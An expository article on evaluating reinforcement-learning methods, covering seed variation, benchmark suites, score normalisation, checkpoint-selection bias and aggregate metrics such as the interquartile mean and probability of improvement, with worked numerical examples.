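# Comparing scaling methods in reinforcement learning: aggregate scores, repeated runs and confidence intervals

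## Background: runs, seeds, benchmarks and scaling methods

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act by trial and error, from rewards. Researchers compare methods by training each one several times on a collection of tasks, scoring every training run, and combining the scores into one number per method, which determines the ranking. That number changes when someone repeats the experiment, and with the handful of runs that most papers use, it can change by as much as the methods differ. Claims about scaling, which attribute a better agent to a larger network or to more computation per step of experience, have the same problem because they rely on the same kind of experiment.

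### Agents, runs and seeds

The learner is the *agent*, and whatever it acts in, a video game or a simulated robot for instance, is its *environment*. At each step the agent receives a description of the environment's current state and chooses an action; the environment answers with a new state and a number, the reward. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its *policy*. An *episode* is one pass through the task, such as one game from start to finish, and the *return* is the total reward along the way. Most algorithms learn from a discounted version,

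$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

in which a factor γ just below 1 makes late rewards count for less. Evaluation on Atari games drops the discount. The score there is the plain sum of rewards, as Machado, Bellemare and colleagues explain in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017), and they warn that a high score need not mean good play: in some games an agent can circle through small rewards and ignore the point of the game.

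In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) distinguish an agent from the *algorithm*, the procedure that produces agents. An algorithm has *hyperparameters*, settings such as the learning rate or network size that the researcher fixes before training starts. In their analogy of rats in a maze, an algorithm with all its hyperparameters set corresponds to a subspecies of rat, and an agent corresponds to one animal. Nobody would describe the subspecies after watching a single rat run the maze once.

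A *run* is one complete training of one method on one task, and it ends in one score. Two runs of the same code with the same hyperparameters usually end in different scores. Patterson and colleagues liken the causes to nature and nurture. A neural network starts from random weights, so agents differ before they have seen any data. They then see different data, because most agents choose some actions at random to explore, and the environment may also contain chance events. An agent's actions determine what data it learns from next, so a small early difference can grow. Even when Patterson and colleagues trained 30 agents on a small maze with the same simple table-based algorithm, which uses no neural network, the best and the worst performed very differently.

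Benchmark designers partly decide how much randomness the environment contributes. The Atari 2600 console had no source of randomness, so the same actions from the start of a game always led to the same outcome. Machado and colleagues tested an algorithm that exploits this, the "Brute", which follows the best sequence of actions it has found so far. On the game Asterix it averaged 6,909 points, about twice the 3,501 of DQN, the 2015 deep Q-network that first brought neural networks to human level on many of these games. They then introduced *sticky actions*, where, with probability 0.25 at each time step, the emulator repeats the previous action instead of executing the new one. With this change, the Brute's average fell to 308 points, while DQN's fell by about a tenth.

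A computer draws its random numbers from a deterministic generator, and the *seed* is the number that starts it. Repeated runs normally use different seeds. A fixed seed sometimes reproduces a run exactly. For a deterministic robot simulator, *GzDRL* (2026) reports five runs with one seed whose learning curves coincide, and five runs with different seeds whose curves spread widely. Graphics processors (GPUs) and their software often cause runs with the same seed to differ. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, trained one Atari agent twice with each of 100 seeds and found only a small correlation between the two sets of scores. *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) examines such sources of variation one at a time instead of grouping them together under the seed.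 The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives code that forces deterministic operations, with the warning that it can slow training and may not cover every operation.

Agarwal and colleagues argue against relying on fixed seeds. Even if fixing the seeds made runs exactly repeatable, the results would not show whether a method does as well with other seeds, and the chosen set may happen to favour one algorithm.

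### The table of scores

A method trained N times on each of M tasks yields a table with M rows and N columns, in which the entry $x_{m,n}$ is the score of run n on task m. Five runs on each of 26 games, for example, give 130 scores. Games count points on very different scales, so researchers first rescale each score between two reference points, often random play (0) and an average human (1); the result is a *normalised score*. An *aggregate score* then condenses the whole table into one number. The simplest averages each row,

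$$\bar{x}_m = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} x_{m,n},$$

and takes the mean of the M row averages. The median and the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of all scores, are common alternatives.

Agarwal and colleagues treat each entry as a random draw from a distribution that depends on the method and the task. The *true value* of an aggregate score is what a researcher with unlimited runs would compute, using the expected score on each task instead of the row average. A real experiment gives only a *point estimate*, and a second experiment with fresh runs would give another. The method with the higher true value is better on that measure, even if its point estimate is lower. The true value applies only to one set of tasks, one length of training and one choice of hyperparameters, and extra runs under those conditions can't show how the method would perform under others.

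### The benchmark suites

The oldest of the commonly used task suites is the Arcade Learning Environment, an interface to some 60 Atari games. The standard training length is 200 million frames per game, or about 38 days of play in real time. The Atari 100k benchmark goes back to *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari* (Kaiser, Babaeizadeh and colleagues, 2019), which studied learning from little data. It allows 100,000 steps on each of 26 games. Each step lasts four frames, so an agent gets 400,000 frames per game, or about two hours of play, which is 1/500 of the standard length.

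In the DeepMind Control Suite, the agent moves simulated bodies by applying continuous forces instead of pressing buttons. According to *dm_control* (2020), nearly all the tasks give a reward between 0 and 1 at each step and last 1,000 steps, so their returns range from 0 to 1,000. The tasks differ greatly in difficulty. By the count in *V-Simba* (2026), the simplest has 3 state dimensions and 1 action dimension, and the most complex has 223 and 38.

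MetaWorld is a benchmark of 50 manipulation tasks for a simulated robot arm, such as closing a drawer, scored by success rate. More than one version has been used under that name. In *Meta-World+*, McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025) describe how new reward functions replaced the original ones without clear documentation. PaCo, a method for learning several tasks at once, reached 26.2% success on a ten-task set with the old rewards and 73.6% with the new. If a table combines results from papers that used different versions, the differences in scores may therefore reflect the versions more than the methods.

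Procgen, which Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues introduced in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019), consists of 16 games. A program generates a nearly unlimited number of levels for each game. A researcher can train an agent on a fixed set of levels, 500 at the hard setting, and test it on the full range.

These experiments take a lot of compute, which is the main reason N, the number of runs, stays small. One Procgen run of 200 million steps took Cobbe and colleagues about 24 GPU-hours, and Agarwal and colleagues estimated that five runs on each of 50-odd Atari games take more than 1,000 GPU-days.

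### Larger networks and changed algorithms

Many agents learn an action-value function, Q(s, a), which estimates the return from taking action a in state s and following the policy from there. When there are only a few possible actions, as on an Atari joystick, the agent can pick the one with the highest value, as DQN does. Continuous actions, such as forces, are too numerous to compare one by one, so actor-critic methods train an *actor* to choose them. The *critic* estimates the values, and the actor, usually a separate network, learns to choose actions that the critic rates highly. Ma, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling DRL for Decision Making*, count Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) among the most widely used algorithms of this type. Both SAC and DQN store past experience in a *replay buffer* and sample from it for their gradient updates, the small corrections through which they learn.

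*Architectural scaling* makes networks larger by adding units to each layer (width) or adding more layers (depth). Cobbe and colleagues multiplied the width of a convolutional network by two and by four, which multiplies the number of parameters by roughly 4 and 16. Increasing size alone can make an agent worse, so larger networks usually come with design changes. *Layer normalisation* rescales the signals in a layer to a standard mean and spread, which keeps them from growing too large. A *residual block* adds its input to its output, so the layers inside it need to learn only a correction. Nauman, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2024) use both in BRO, the method presented in *Bigger, Regularized, Optimistic*. Its critic starts with one dense layer, followed by residual blocks of two dense layers each, with layer normalisation after each of these dense layers. The critic has about 5 million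 parameters, roughly seven times the usual number for SAC.

An *algorithmic change* alters how the agent learns or explores and can leave the network unchanged. Much of this work concerns value estimation. An agent that always picks the highest of several noisy estimates tends to pick overestimates, and clipped double Q-learning counters this by training two critics and using the lower value. Optimistic exploration methods steer the agent toward actions that might be better than their current estimates. Another option is to raise the *replay ratio*, the number of gradient updates per environment step, to learn more from the same experience.

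In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) argue that agents overfit to their earliest experience, and they propose network resets as a remedy. In one experiment, they updated a SAC agent 100,000 times on its first 100 data points, then resumed normal training. Almost a million steps later, the agent had still not recovered. In another, an agent with nine updates per step performed poorly, but a fresh agent that started with its replay buffer improved rapidly. The data were therefore good enough, but the first agent's network could not learn from them. Their method reinitialises the last layers at regular intervals and keeps the replay buffer. For SAC, whose networks are small, they reset the networks entirely every 200,000 steps.

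The two approaches overlap, because the replay ratio is itself a scaling axis. Nauman and colleagues vary it alongside model size, *SimBa* (2024) describes it as a way to scale computation time, and Ma and colleagues classify it under training budget. Extra updates and larger networks affect computation time differently, since updates must happen one after another while a GPU can do much of a larger network's work in parallel. Published methods also combine several changes. BRO has a larger critic than SAC, but it also resets its networks, explores optimistically and makes ten updates per step, where SAC by default makes one. Finding out which of these differences explains a higher score for BRO than for SAC requires experiments that change one at a time.

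### From five runs to a hundred

Agarwal and colleagues counted the runs in well-known papers and found that five or fewer became common with DQN. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) showed that five runs can be too few to measure an algorithm's performance reliably. They trained the TRPO algorithm ten times on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, changing only the random seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms, and a t-test gave p = 0.0016.

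Both groups of runs came from the same algorithm, so there was no real difference to detect. A sound test would return a p-value that low for about one random split in 600, so either the split was very unlucky or the test, which they averaged over the whole of training, overstated the evidence. Either way, averages of five runs can differ enough for a reader to see an improvement where there is none.

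In their review of earlier papers, most had reported three or five runs, and some had reported only the best two, three or five from a larger number. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) describes the reviewed papers as using five seeds or fewer, which is nearly right, though one entry in the list reads "3-9".

Network size and implementation affected results as well as seeds. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the algorithm PPO reached a return of 2,790 with a policy network of two 64-unit layers, but 61 with layers of 400 and 300 units. Each update changed the larger network's policy about 33 times as much, and Henderson and colleagues suggest that a network of that size may need its own learning rate and other settings. Three public implementations of TRPO, with nominally the same settings, averaged returns of 1,939, 834 and 205 on HalfCheetah.

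These experiments covered single tasks, so they did not show how much chance distorts a comparison over a whole suite. To measure that, Agarwal and colleagues trained six algorithms 100 times on each of the 26 games in Atari 100k, where one run takes only three to five hours on a GPU. The algorithms were DER, OTR, CURL, SPR, DrQ and DrQ(ε), a variant of DrQ with more standard settings for random actions. These 15,600 runs, plus another 100 per game for DER, brought the total to 18,200 and took roughly 2,400 to 3,600 GPU-days. Each run's score is its average return over 100 episodes after training.

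The full set of runs provides an estimate of the true scores. Researchers can draw three, five or ten of the 100 runs per game at random and compute the aggregate score that a small study would have published. Repeating this many thousands of times shows how much such scores vary by chance. The extra runs for DER give a more precise reference value for checking the statistical methods. A hundred runs still leave some error in that reference, and the range of algorithms is narrow. All six build on Rainbow, an extension of DQN, and learn from about two hours of play, and none has a larger network as its main idea. The dataset therefore measures chance variation among algorithmic changes, and its figures apply to architectural scaling only if the results of larger networks vary between runs in a similar way.

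## From a training run to a normalised score

An agent changes throughout training, and the network at the last step may not be the best one the run produced. To fill in the single entry $x_{m,n}$ in the table of scores, a researcher has to decide when to test the agent, how many episodes to use, and what scale to report the result on.

### Evaluating the agent

The protocol of the first Atari benchmark was to train an agent for a fixed period, switch learning off, and average the returns of some evaluation episodes. The DQN experiments tested the agent at intervals during training and reported the best policy found. Machado and colleagues prefer to average the returns of the last k training episodes, with no separate test phase. This measures how well an agent plays while it is still learning, so a method whose performance collapses late in training gets a low score.

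Machado and colleagues illustrate the difference with the game Centipede. An older algorithm, Sarsa(λ) with hand-designed features, reached a high score early, but its performance then collapsed. DQN peaked much lower but was more stable. Sarsa(λ) still comes out ahead on both the best score and the area under the learning curve, so neither measure reveals the collapse. They therefore report the average score over the last 100 episodes before 10, 50, 100 and 200 million frames, which also lets others compare methods at shorter training lengths. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) recommends reporting results at the same four points.

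Running more episodes gives a more precise estimate of one trained agent's performance. If an agent succeeds about half the time, a success rate from 100 episodes has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5/100}$, or 5 percentage points, and halving that error takes four times as many episodes. More episodes don't measure how much results vary between training runs. Recent papers sometimes report only the variation between evaluations of the same trained agent. *Credit Where It Matters* (2026), which trains agents to work in a computer terminal, reports a standard deviation from three evaluations of one checkpoint and labels it as evaluation variability for a fixed checkpoint.

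Scores also depend on how the agent picks actions during the test. The original DrQ code takes a random action 5% of the time in evaluation, compared with 0.1% in the more standard DrQ(ε). A policy that outputs probabilities can sample from them or always take the most likely action. On eight Procgen games, the agents in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (2026) averaged a normalised test score of 0.19 when they sampled and 0.05 when they took the most likely action. Sampling scored higher on CoinRun (0.14 against −0.29) but lower on FruitBot (0.72 against 0.81).

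### The best checkpoint

A *checkpoint* is a copy of the network saved during training. Reporting the best of several checkpoints looks harmless, but each checkpoint's score is only an estimate, and the highest estimate tends to be one that luck pushed up. If the true values are $v_1, \dots, v_K$ and the unbiased estimates are $\hat v_1, \dots, \hat v_K$, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_k \hat v_k\big] \;\ge\; \max_k v_k.$$

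Suppose an agent has stopped improving, so all its checkpoints are equally good, and each checkpoint's estimated score has independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 5 points. The best of 10 estimates will on average be 7.7 points above the true score, and the best of 20 will be 9.3 points above it. This bias grows with the noise, so reporting the best checkpoint's score favours methods with erratic scores.

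On Atari 100k, the effect was large enough to reverse a published ranking. For each run, the CURL paper reported the highest score from 10 evaluations during training and compared it with end-of-training scores for DER, an older method. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER by CURL's protocol, it scored far above CURL's published figures. They also compared both methods at the end of training, and their 100 runs per game gave strong evidence that DER was better.

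SUNRISE, another method tested against DER, took its maximum elsewhere: over eight hyperparameter settings, chosen separately for each game, with three runs per setting. Agarwal and colleagues imitated this for DER with a dummy hyperparameter, one that has no effect on the agent, so that the eight "settings" differed only by chance. DER's score rose enough to account for much of SUNRISE's reported advantage. (Choosing among settings that really differ raises a further problem, the fairness of tuning budgets.)

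The gap between an agent's best and final scores is partly bias, but some agents also get worse as training continues. *BiGym 2.0* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of household tasks for a simulated humanoid robot, compared the best of about 20 checkpoints with the average of the last five, using nine tasks and three runs per task. The best checkpoint scored 5.5 points higher for DP, an imitation-learning method, and 13.6 points higher for DEAS, which learns by reinforcement from recorded demonstrations. Much of the DEAS gap came from one task, closing a dishwasher, where its runs peaked at 97.0% on average and ended at 27.2%. The choice of protocol also changed the ranking on moving a single plate, where ACT, another imitation method, led DP by 70.0% to 67.3% at the peak but trailed by 60.1% to 61.7% over the last five checkpoints. With three runs and margins this small, neither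 ranking is reliable.

Some researchers defend reporting the maximum across runs because a user could train an agent N times and keep the best. Agarwal and colleagues reply that training N times and selecting the best agent is a different algorithm. Each set of N runs gives only one score for that algorithm, so measuring its performance requires repeating the whole procedure.

Selecting a checkpoint is legitimate if the reported score comes from fresh data. Machado and colleagues suggest a second, independent evaluation of the chosen checkpoint. *Credit Where It Matters* selects on validation tasks and reports on a separate benchmark. The method in *For SALE* (2023) selects during training. It judges each policy by its worst return over a few training episodes and keeps the best policy so far, without using the evaluation episodes. Those training episodes count towards the agent's budget.

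The rule for choosing which checkpoint to score matters more when the differences between methods are small. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026), on reinforcement learning for language models, rescored 24 trained variants under several rules. Scoring each variant's best checkpoint, instead of the one at a fixed training budget, raised the baselines by 1.98 points on average and the paper's own methods by 1.71. The main results held, but in several comparisons where the lead was less than a point, a different method came out ahead.

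### Rescaling the score

The raw return still has to go onto a scale that other tasks share. For a score s on task m, with a low reference $L_m$ and a high reference $H_m$, the normalised score is

$$z = \frac{s - L_m}{H_m - L_m}.$$

*The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), the paper that introduced the Atari benchmark, already has this formula. In the game Breakout, random play scores 1.7 and the human reference is 30.5, according to the table in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026). The agent Dreamer scored 384 in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), so its normalised score is

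$$\frac{384 - 1.7}{30.5 - 1.7} = \frac{382.3}{28.8} \approx 13.3.$$

In Pong, the random and human reference scores are −20.7 and 14.6, and the maximum score is 21. A perfect agent's normalised score is therefore (21 + 20.7)/(14.6 + 20.7), or about 1.18. In an average over games, Dreamer's result in Breakout contributes about eleven times as much as a perfect score in Pong.

### Choosing the references

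*The Arcade Learning Environment* first normalised scores using only random play as a reference, dividing each score by the absolute value of the random agent's. In Freeway, a random agent scores almost nothing, so ordinary scores of 10 to 20 became thousands. The paper also tried using the lowest and highest scores among the compared algorithms as references. This keeps every value between 0 and 1, but the best algorithm on a game gets 1 however badly it plays. In Venture, one agent got a 1 though no agent came close to a human's score. Adding an algorithm to the comparison can also change the other algorithms' normalised scores.

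Human references avoid this and have become the convention on Atari. The "human" is the games tester from the DQN experiments, whose results were uneven. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020), which introduced the agent DreamerV2, lists Crazy Climber, James Bond and Video Pinball as games where the tester did poorly. Agents reach very high normalised scores on these games, so a few such games can dominate a mean. On James Bond, for example, two of the methods that Agarwal and colleagues examined scored above 50.

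World records are a more demanding reference. In Breakout the record is 864, and using it lowers Dreamer's normalised score from 13.3 to 0.44. Over all the Atari games in that study, Dreamer's mean is 33.8 with the human reference and 0.74 with the record, so whether it counts as superhuman depends on the reference. Records can take many hours of play, but the usual limit stops an agent after 30 minutes, so *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* raises the limit to 100 hours.

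If a task has a known maximum score, that can serve as the high reference. For the DeepMind Control Suite, researchers divide scores by 1,000. For Procgen, Cobbe and colleagues worked out the maximum directly in 11 of the 16 games. In three others they averaged the best achievable reward over many generated levels, and in StarPilot and FruitBot they used the score of the PPO algorithm after 8 billion steps. Their low reference is the score of a policy trained with its observations masked, which shows what an agent can achieve without seeing the game. A score of zero on this scale is therefore usually better than that of random play, which scored −0.34 on CoinRun's test levels in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*.

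Many Procgen papers instead divide each score by PPO's, because their methods build on PPO and the ratio shows the improvement. Agarwal and colleagues found that these PPO-normalised scores have a heavy tail, with a few tasks producing values far above the rest and largely determining the mean. This happens because even a modest improvement multiplies the score several times over where PPO has barely learned a game, while no method can gain much in proportion where PPO is already close to the maximum score.

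Two invented results on real Procgen scales show how dividing by PPO's score differs from minimum-maximum normalisation. In BigFish (minimum 1, maximum 40), suppose PPO scores 4 and a new method scores 14. In CoinRun (minimum 5, maximum 10), suppose PPO scores 8.5 and the new method 9.5. The ratios to PPO are 3.5 and 1.12, so BigFish contributes a gain of 2.5 and CoinRun only 0.12. With minimum-maximum normalisation, the new method improves on PPO from 0.08 to 0.33 in BigFish and from 0.70 to 0.90 in CoinRun, so the two gains are similar. Agarwal and colleagues recommend this scale for Procgen. *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (2021), the report on a Procgen competition, defends ranking by the mean because almost every normalised score lies between 0 and 1, so a few games are unlikely to dominate.

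In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed dataset without acting in the environment, and its score can be normalised against that dataset. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (Omi, Bae and colleagues, 2026) sets the high reference to the average return in the dataset and the low one to the average of 100 random trajectories. A score of 1 therefore means that the agent matches the policy that generated the data, which the paper calls the "expert" even though it may have been mediocre. The same behaviour in the same environment can also get different scores on different datasets. If random play returns 0, an agent with a return of 500 scores 2.0 on a dataset that averages 250 and 0.5 on one that averages 1,000.

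### How references reverse a ranking

Consider two methods on two games in which random play scores 0:

| | Method A | Method B | Human | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game 1 | 300 | 100 | 100 | 2,000 |
| Game 2 | 200 | 500 | 1,000 | 1,250 |

With the human reference, A scores 3.0 and 0.2, a mean of 1.60, and B scores 1.0 and 0.5, a mean of 0.75. With the record, A scores 0.15 and 0.16, a mean of 0.155, and B scores 0.05 and 0.40, a mean of 0.225. A's mean is about twice B's on the first scale but clearly lower on the second, even though the agents' raw scores are the same.

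The formula explains why. In the difference between two means, the low reference cancels from the numerator:

$$\bar z_A - \bar z_B = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{\bar s_{A,m} - \bar s_{B,m}}{H_m - L_m}.$$

Each task's raw difference thus gets a weight of $1/(H_m - L_m)$, so the choice of references determines the weights. If every high reference exceeds its low one, changing the references can reverse the ranking of two methods only when each method scores higher on at least one task.

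In the results table of *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models*, the ranking of Rainbow and IQN, two successors to DQN, depends on the reference score used for normalisation. Over 55 games, Rainbow has a higher mean than IQN with the human reference (9.12 against 8.85) but a lower one with the world record (0.17 against 0.21). Each method's two means come from the same game scores, so chance variation between runs can't explain the reversal, though it might explain Rainbow's small lead with the human reference.

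### Settings that change the task

Two papers can use the same game, protocol and reference scores and still give their agents different tasks. Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, showed this by training DQN under different Atari settings, with five runs for each. One setting was *frame skip*, the number of frames for which the emulator repeats each chosen action. Early work used five, and the current default is four. Another was *frame stacking*, the number of recent images the network receives together, which lets it detect motion. Changing either setting had a large effect on DQN's performance on a set of five games.

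Castro found large effects from two further options, the set of available actions and whether losing a life ends an episode. The Atari joystick and button allow 18 actions, but most software libraries offer only those that do something different in the game being played, which leaves eight in Phoenix. Of the libraries Castro examined, Dopamine and Gymnasium continue until the game is over by default, while CleanRL and StableBaselines3 signal an end at each lost life. The signal may teach an agent to avoid dying, but it can also hurt performance, and it relies on game-specific information. Machado and colleagues advise against it. A researcher who takes a baseline from one library and builds a new method in another could mistake the effect of these different defaults for an effect of the method.

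Sticky actions can overturn a ranking, as the Brute's collapse on Asterix showed. Starting positions can also affect scores. Some studies begin test episodes partway through a human's game, and an agent that starts late in a game of Pong can no longer reach 21 points. The reference scores normally stay fixed when these settings change, so normalised scores look as comparable as before even though they partly reflect the difference in the task.

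### What the agent optimises and what papers report

The discounted return that agents learn from can differ greatly from the undiscounted score that Atari papers report. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$ of its value, and 100 steps is less than seven seconds of play at four frames per step. Suppose one policy collects 10 points immediately and another collects 20 points after 100 steps. The first has the higher discounted return (10 against 7.3), even though the second would have the higher published score.

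Reward clipping widens the gap between the rewards used in training and the reported score. Standard Atari code follows DQN in limiting every reward to between −1 and 1 during training, so that one learning rate works for all games. Rewards of 1 and 1,000 are therefore identical in training, although the reported score counts both in full.

There are good reasons to train agents on discounted return but evaluate them on undiscounted return. Machado and colleagues note that agents generally score better on undiscounted return when they train on discounted return, and Castro points out that undiscounted scores can be compared across agents with different discount factors. Castro asks researchers to report the discount factors used in training and evaluation, and to use the same evaluation factor for every method they compare. Changing only the training discount factor can raise or lower a published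 score, because it changes which policy the agent is looking for.

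## Mean, median, interquartile mean and other summaries

After normalising every run's score, a researcher still has to combine the scores from M tasks, with N runs each, into one number. Common ways of doing this can rank the same two methods in opposite orders. The example below uses invented scores for two agents, with four runs on each of four tasks, and is simple enough to check by hand.

| Task | Agent A: runs | A: mean | Agent B: runs | B: mean |
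|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.25 | 0, 0, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.5, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7 | 0.60 | 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 1.0 | 0.90 | 0.7, 0.8, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 1.0, 1.1, 1.1, 1.2 | 1.10 | 6, 7, 7, 8 | 7.00 |

Scores are scaled so that random play is 0 and human performance is 1. Method A scores slightly higher than method B on tasks 1 to 3, but B scores about seven times the human level on task 4.

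### The mean and median of task means

The sample mean averages the row averages:

$$\text{Mean} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\bar{x}_m$$

The mean is 0.71 for A and 2.09 for B. Task 4 alone supplies 1.75 of B's 2.09, and on the other three tasks B averages 0.45 against A's 0.58. The mean is the expected score on a task drawn at random from the suite, so it suits a researcher who values a point equally on every task. Valuing points equally is hard to defend on Atari 100k. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026) points out that agents master Breakout, Boxing and Krull fairly easily, and that their very high normalised scores on these games inflate the mean.

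The sample median takes the middle value of the sorted task means, or the average of the two middle values if M is even:

$$\text{Median} = \operatorname{median}(\bar{x}_1, \dots, \bar{x}_M)$$

The median is (0.6 + 0.9)/2 = 0.75 for A and 0.65 for B, so the ranking reverses. B could score 7 or 700 on task 4 without changing its median. The median became the usual summary on Atari 100k because one very high game score has little effect on it.

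Low scores have just as little effect on the median. With 26 games, the median is the average of the 13th and 14th task means, so an agent's scores on its 12 weakest games could all fall to zero without changing it. Agarwal and colleagues object that, once the tasks are ranked, the median depends on the scores on at most two of them.

### The interquartile mean

The interquartile mean (IQM) pools all MN scores, discards the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. If the sorted scores are $x_{(1)} \le \dots \le x_{(MN)}$ and MN is divisible by four,

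$$\text{IQM} = \frac{2}{MN}\sum_{i=MN/4+1}^{3MN/4} x_{(i)}.$$

Each agent in the example has 16 scores, so the IQM drops the lowest four and the highest four. A's middle eight are 0.5, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.9 and 1.0, which average 0.75. B's average 0.65. These values equal the two agents' medians only because the example is so regular. The median is computed from task means, whereas the IQM is computed from individual runs, so a failed run counts as one low score instead of pulling down a task mean.

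The IQM belongs to a family of trimmed means. The ordinary mean trims nothing, the IQM trims 25% from each end, and the median of all pooled scores trims almost 50% from each end.

When MN is not divisible by four, the definition needs a rule for the boundary. Five runs on each of 26 games give 130 scores, a quarter of which is 32.5. The trimmed mean in SciPy, a standard Python library for scientific computing, rounds down, so it discards 32 scores from each end and averages 66. *KernelGenBench* (2026), a benchmark for GPU code written by language models, avoids the rounding by using an integral:

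$$\text{IQM} = \frac{1}{0.5}\int_{0.25}^{0.75} F^{-1}(u)\,du.$$

Here $F^{-1}(u)$ is the quantile function, which gives the score below which a share $u$ of all scores lies. With 130 scores, this formula gives half weight to the 33rd score from each end.

The two rules give nearly the same result for 130 scores but can differ a lot for three. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) computes an IQM for each task from three runs, as $(0.25R_1 + R_2 + 0.25R_3)/1.5$ with the returns in ascending order. For returns of 10, 80 and 90, this gives 70. Rounding down the number of scores to trim would remove none and give the plain mean, 60.

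### The performance profile

A performance profile keeps the whole distribution of scores. For each threshold τ, it shows the share of runs that score above τ:

$$\hat{F}(\tau) = \frac{\text{number of runs with a score above } \tau}{MN}$$

Profiles of this kind come from research on optimisation software, where they compare solving times. For the two agents, some points on the curves are:

| Threshold τ | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 2 |
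|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: share of runs above τ | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0 |
| B: share of runs above τ | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A's curve is at least as high as B's for thresholds below 1, and B's is higher from 1 up to 8. If one curve were at least as high as the other everywhere and higher somewhere, its method would *stochastically dominate* the other, and neither the mean nor the IQM could be higher for the other method. Agarwal and colleagues rarely find such dominance on suites with many tasks, because the curves usually cross. When they cross, different summaries can rank the two methods differently.

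To see how the summaries relate to the curve, draw each of A's 16 scores as a horizontal bar, 1/16 thick and as long as the score, and stack the bars with the longest at the bottom. The right-hand edge of the stack is the performance profile. If no score is negative, the area of the whole stack is the mean:

$$\text{Mean} = \int_0^\infty \hat{F}(\tau)\,d\tau.$$

The IQM uses only the bars between heights 0.25 and 0.75. For A, these eight bars form a horizontal band with an area of 0.375. The band is half as tall as the full stack, so doubling its area gives the average length of its bars, 0.75. Agarwal and Castro (2021), in *RLiable*, describe the IQM as the area under the profile between the 25th and 75th percentile scores, but that is a vertical slice, and its area differs from that of the horizontal band.

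The optimality gap measures the empty space between the bars and a target score γ:

$$\text{Gap}_\gamma = \frac{1}{MN}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\max(\gamma - x_{m,n},\, 0) = \int_0^\gamma \big(1-\hat{F}(\tau)\big)\,d\tau$$

The second form again assumes that no score is negative. A lower gap is better. With the usual target of 1, the gap is 0.31 for A and 0.41 for B, which favours A. All four of B's runs on task 4 exceed the target, so their shortfall is zero, the same as if they had scored exactly 1. The gap therefore suits a researcher who wants every task to reach a certain level and cares little about improvement beyond it.

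The choice of target can change which agent ranks higher. At a target of 1.5 the two agents have equal gaps, and at any higher target B's gap is smaller. If there is no natural target, Agarwal and colleagues suggest plotting the gap over a range of targets. Omi and colleagues use a target of 1 on their dataset-based scale. Where no score can exceed 1, as on the DeepMind Control Suite scale, the gap at a target of 1 is one minus the mean, so it adds no information beyond the mean.

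Two more summaries are easy to read from the same curve. Its height at τ = 1 is the share of runs above human level, which is 0.19 for A and 0.25 for B. Agarwal and colleagues recommend this share over the more common count of games on which an agent's average exceeds the human score. The shortest bars, in the top quarter of the stack, represent the worst 25% of runs. Their average length, which Agarwal and colleagues call difficulty progress, is 0.25 for A and 0.05 for B.

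An older profile, from the paper that introduced the Atari benchmark, shows the share of *tasks* whose mean score exceeds each threshold. One outlier run can shift this curve by a whole task, or 0.25 in the example, but it can shift the run-based curve by at most 1/16. The task-based curve is also biased. Suppose an agent scores 0 in half its runs on a task and 1 in the other half, so its expected score is 0.5. With unlimited runs, the task would not count as exceeding 0.6, but with a single run it counts half the time. The run-based profile is unbiased because the true share of runs above 0.6 is one half, and a sample of any size estimates that share correctly on average.

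### Probability of improvement

The summaries so far treat each method separately. The probability of improvement compares two methods directly, by pairing every run of one with every run of the other on the same task. If A has N runs per task with scores $a_{m,i}$ and B has K runs with scores $b_{m,j}$,

$$P(A > B) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{1}{NK}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{K} S(a_{m,i},\, b_{m,j}),$$

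where S is 1 if A's score is higher, ½ for a tie and 0 otherwise. On task 1, A wins all 16 pairs. On task 2 it wins 11, ties 4 and loses 1, which makes 13 out of 16, and task 3 gives the same result. On task 4 it loses every pair. The average of 1, 0.81, 0.81 and 0 is 0.66.

In the probability of improvement, a lead of 6 points on task 4 counts no more than a lead of 0.01 would. As Agarwal and colleagues note, the measure can't distinguish a method that improves every task by 1% from one that improves every task by 100%. But it doesn't depend on the reference scores. Human references and world records give the same result, because rescaling a task doesn't change which agent scores higher.

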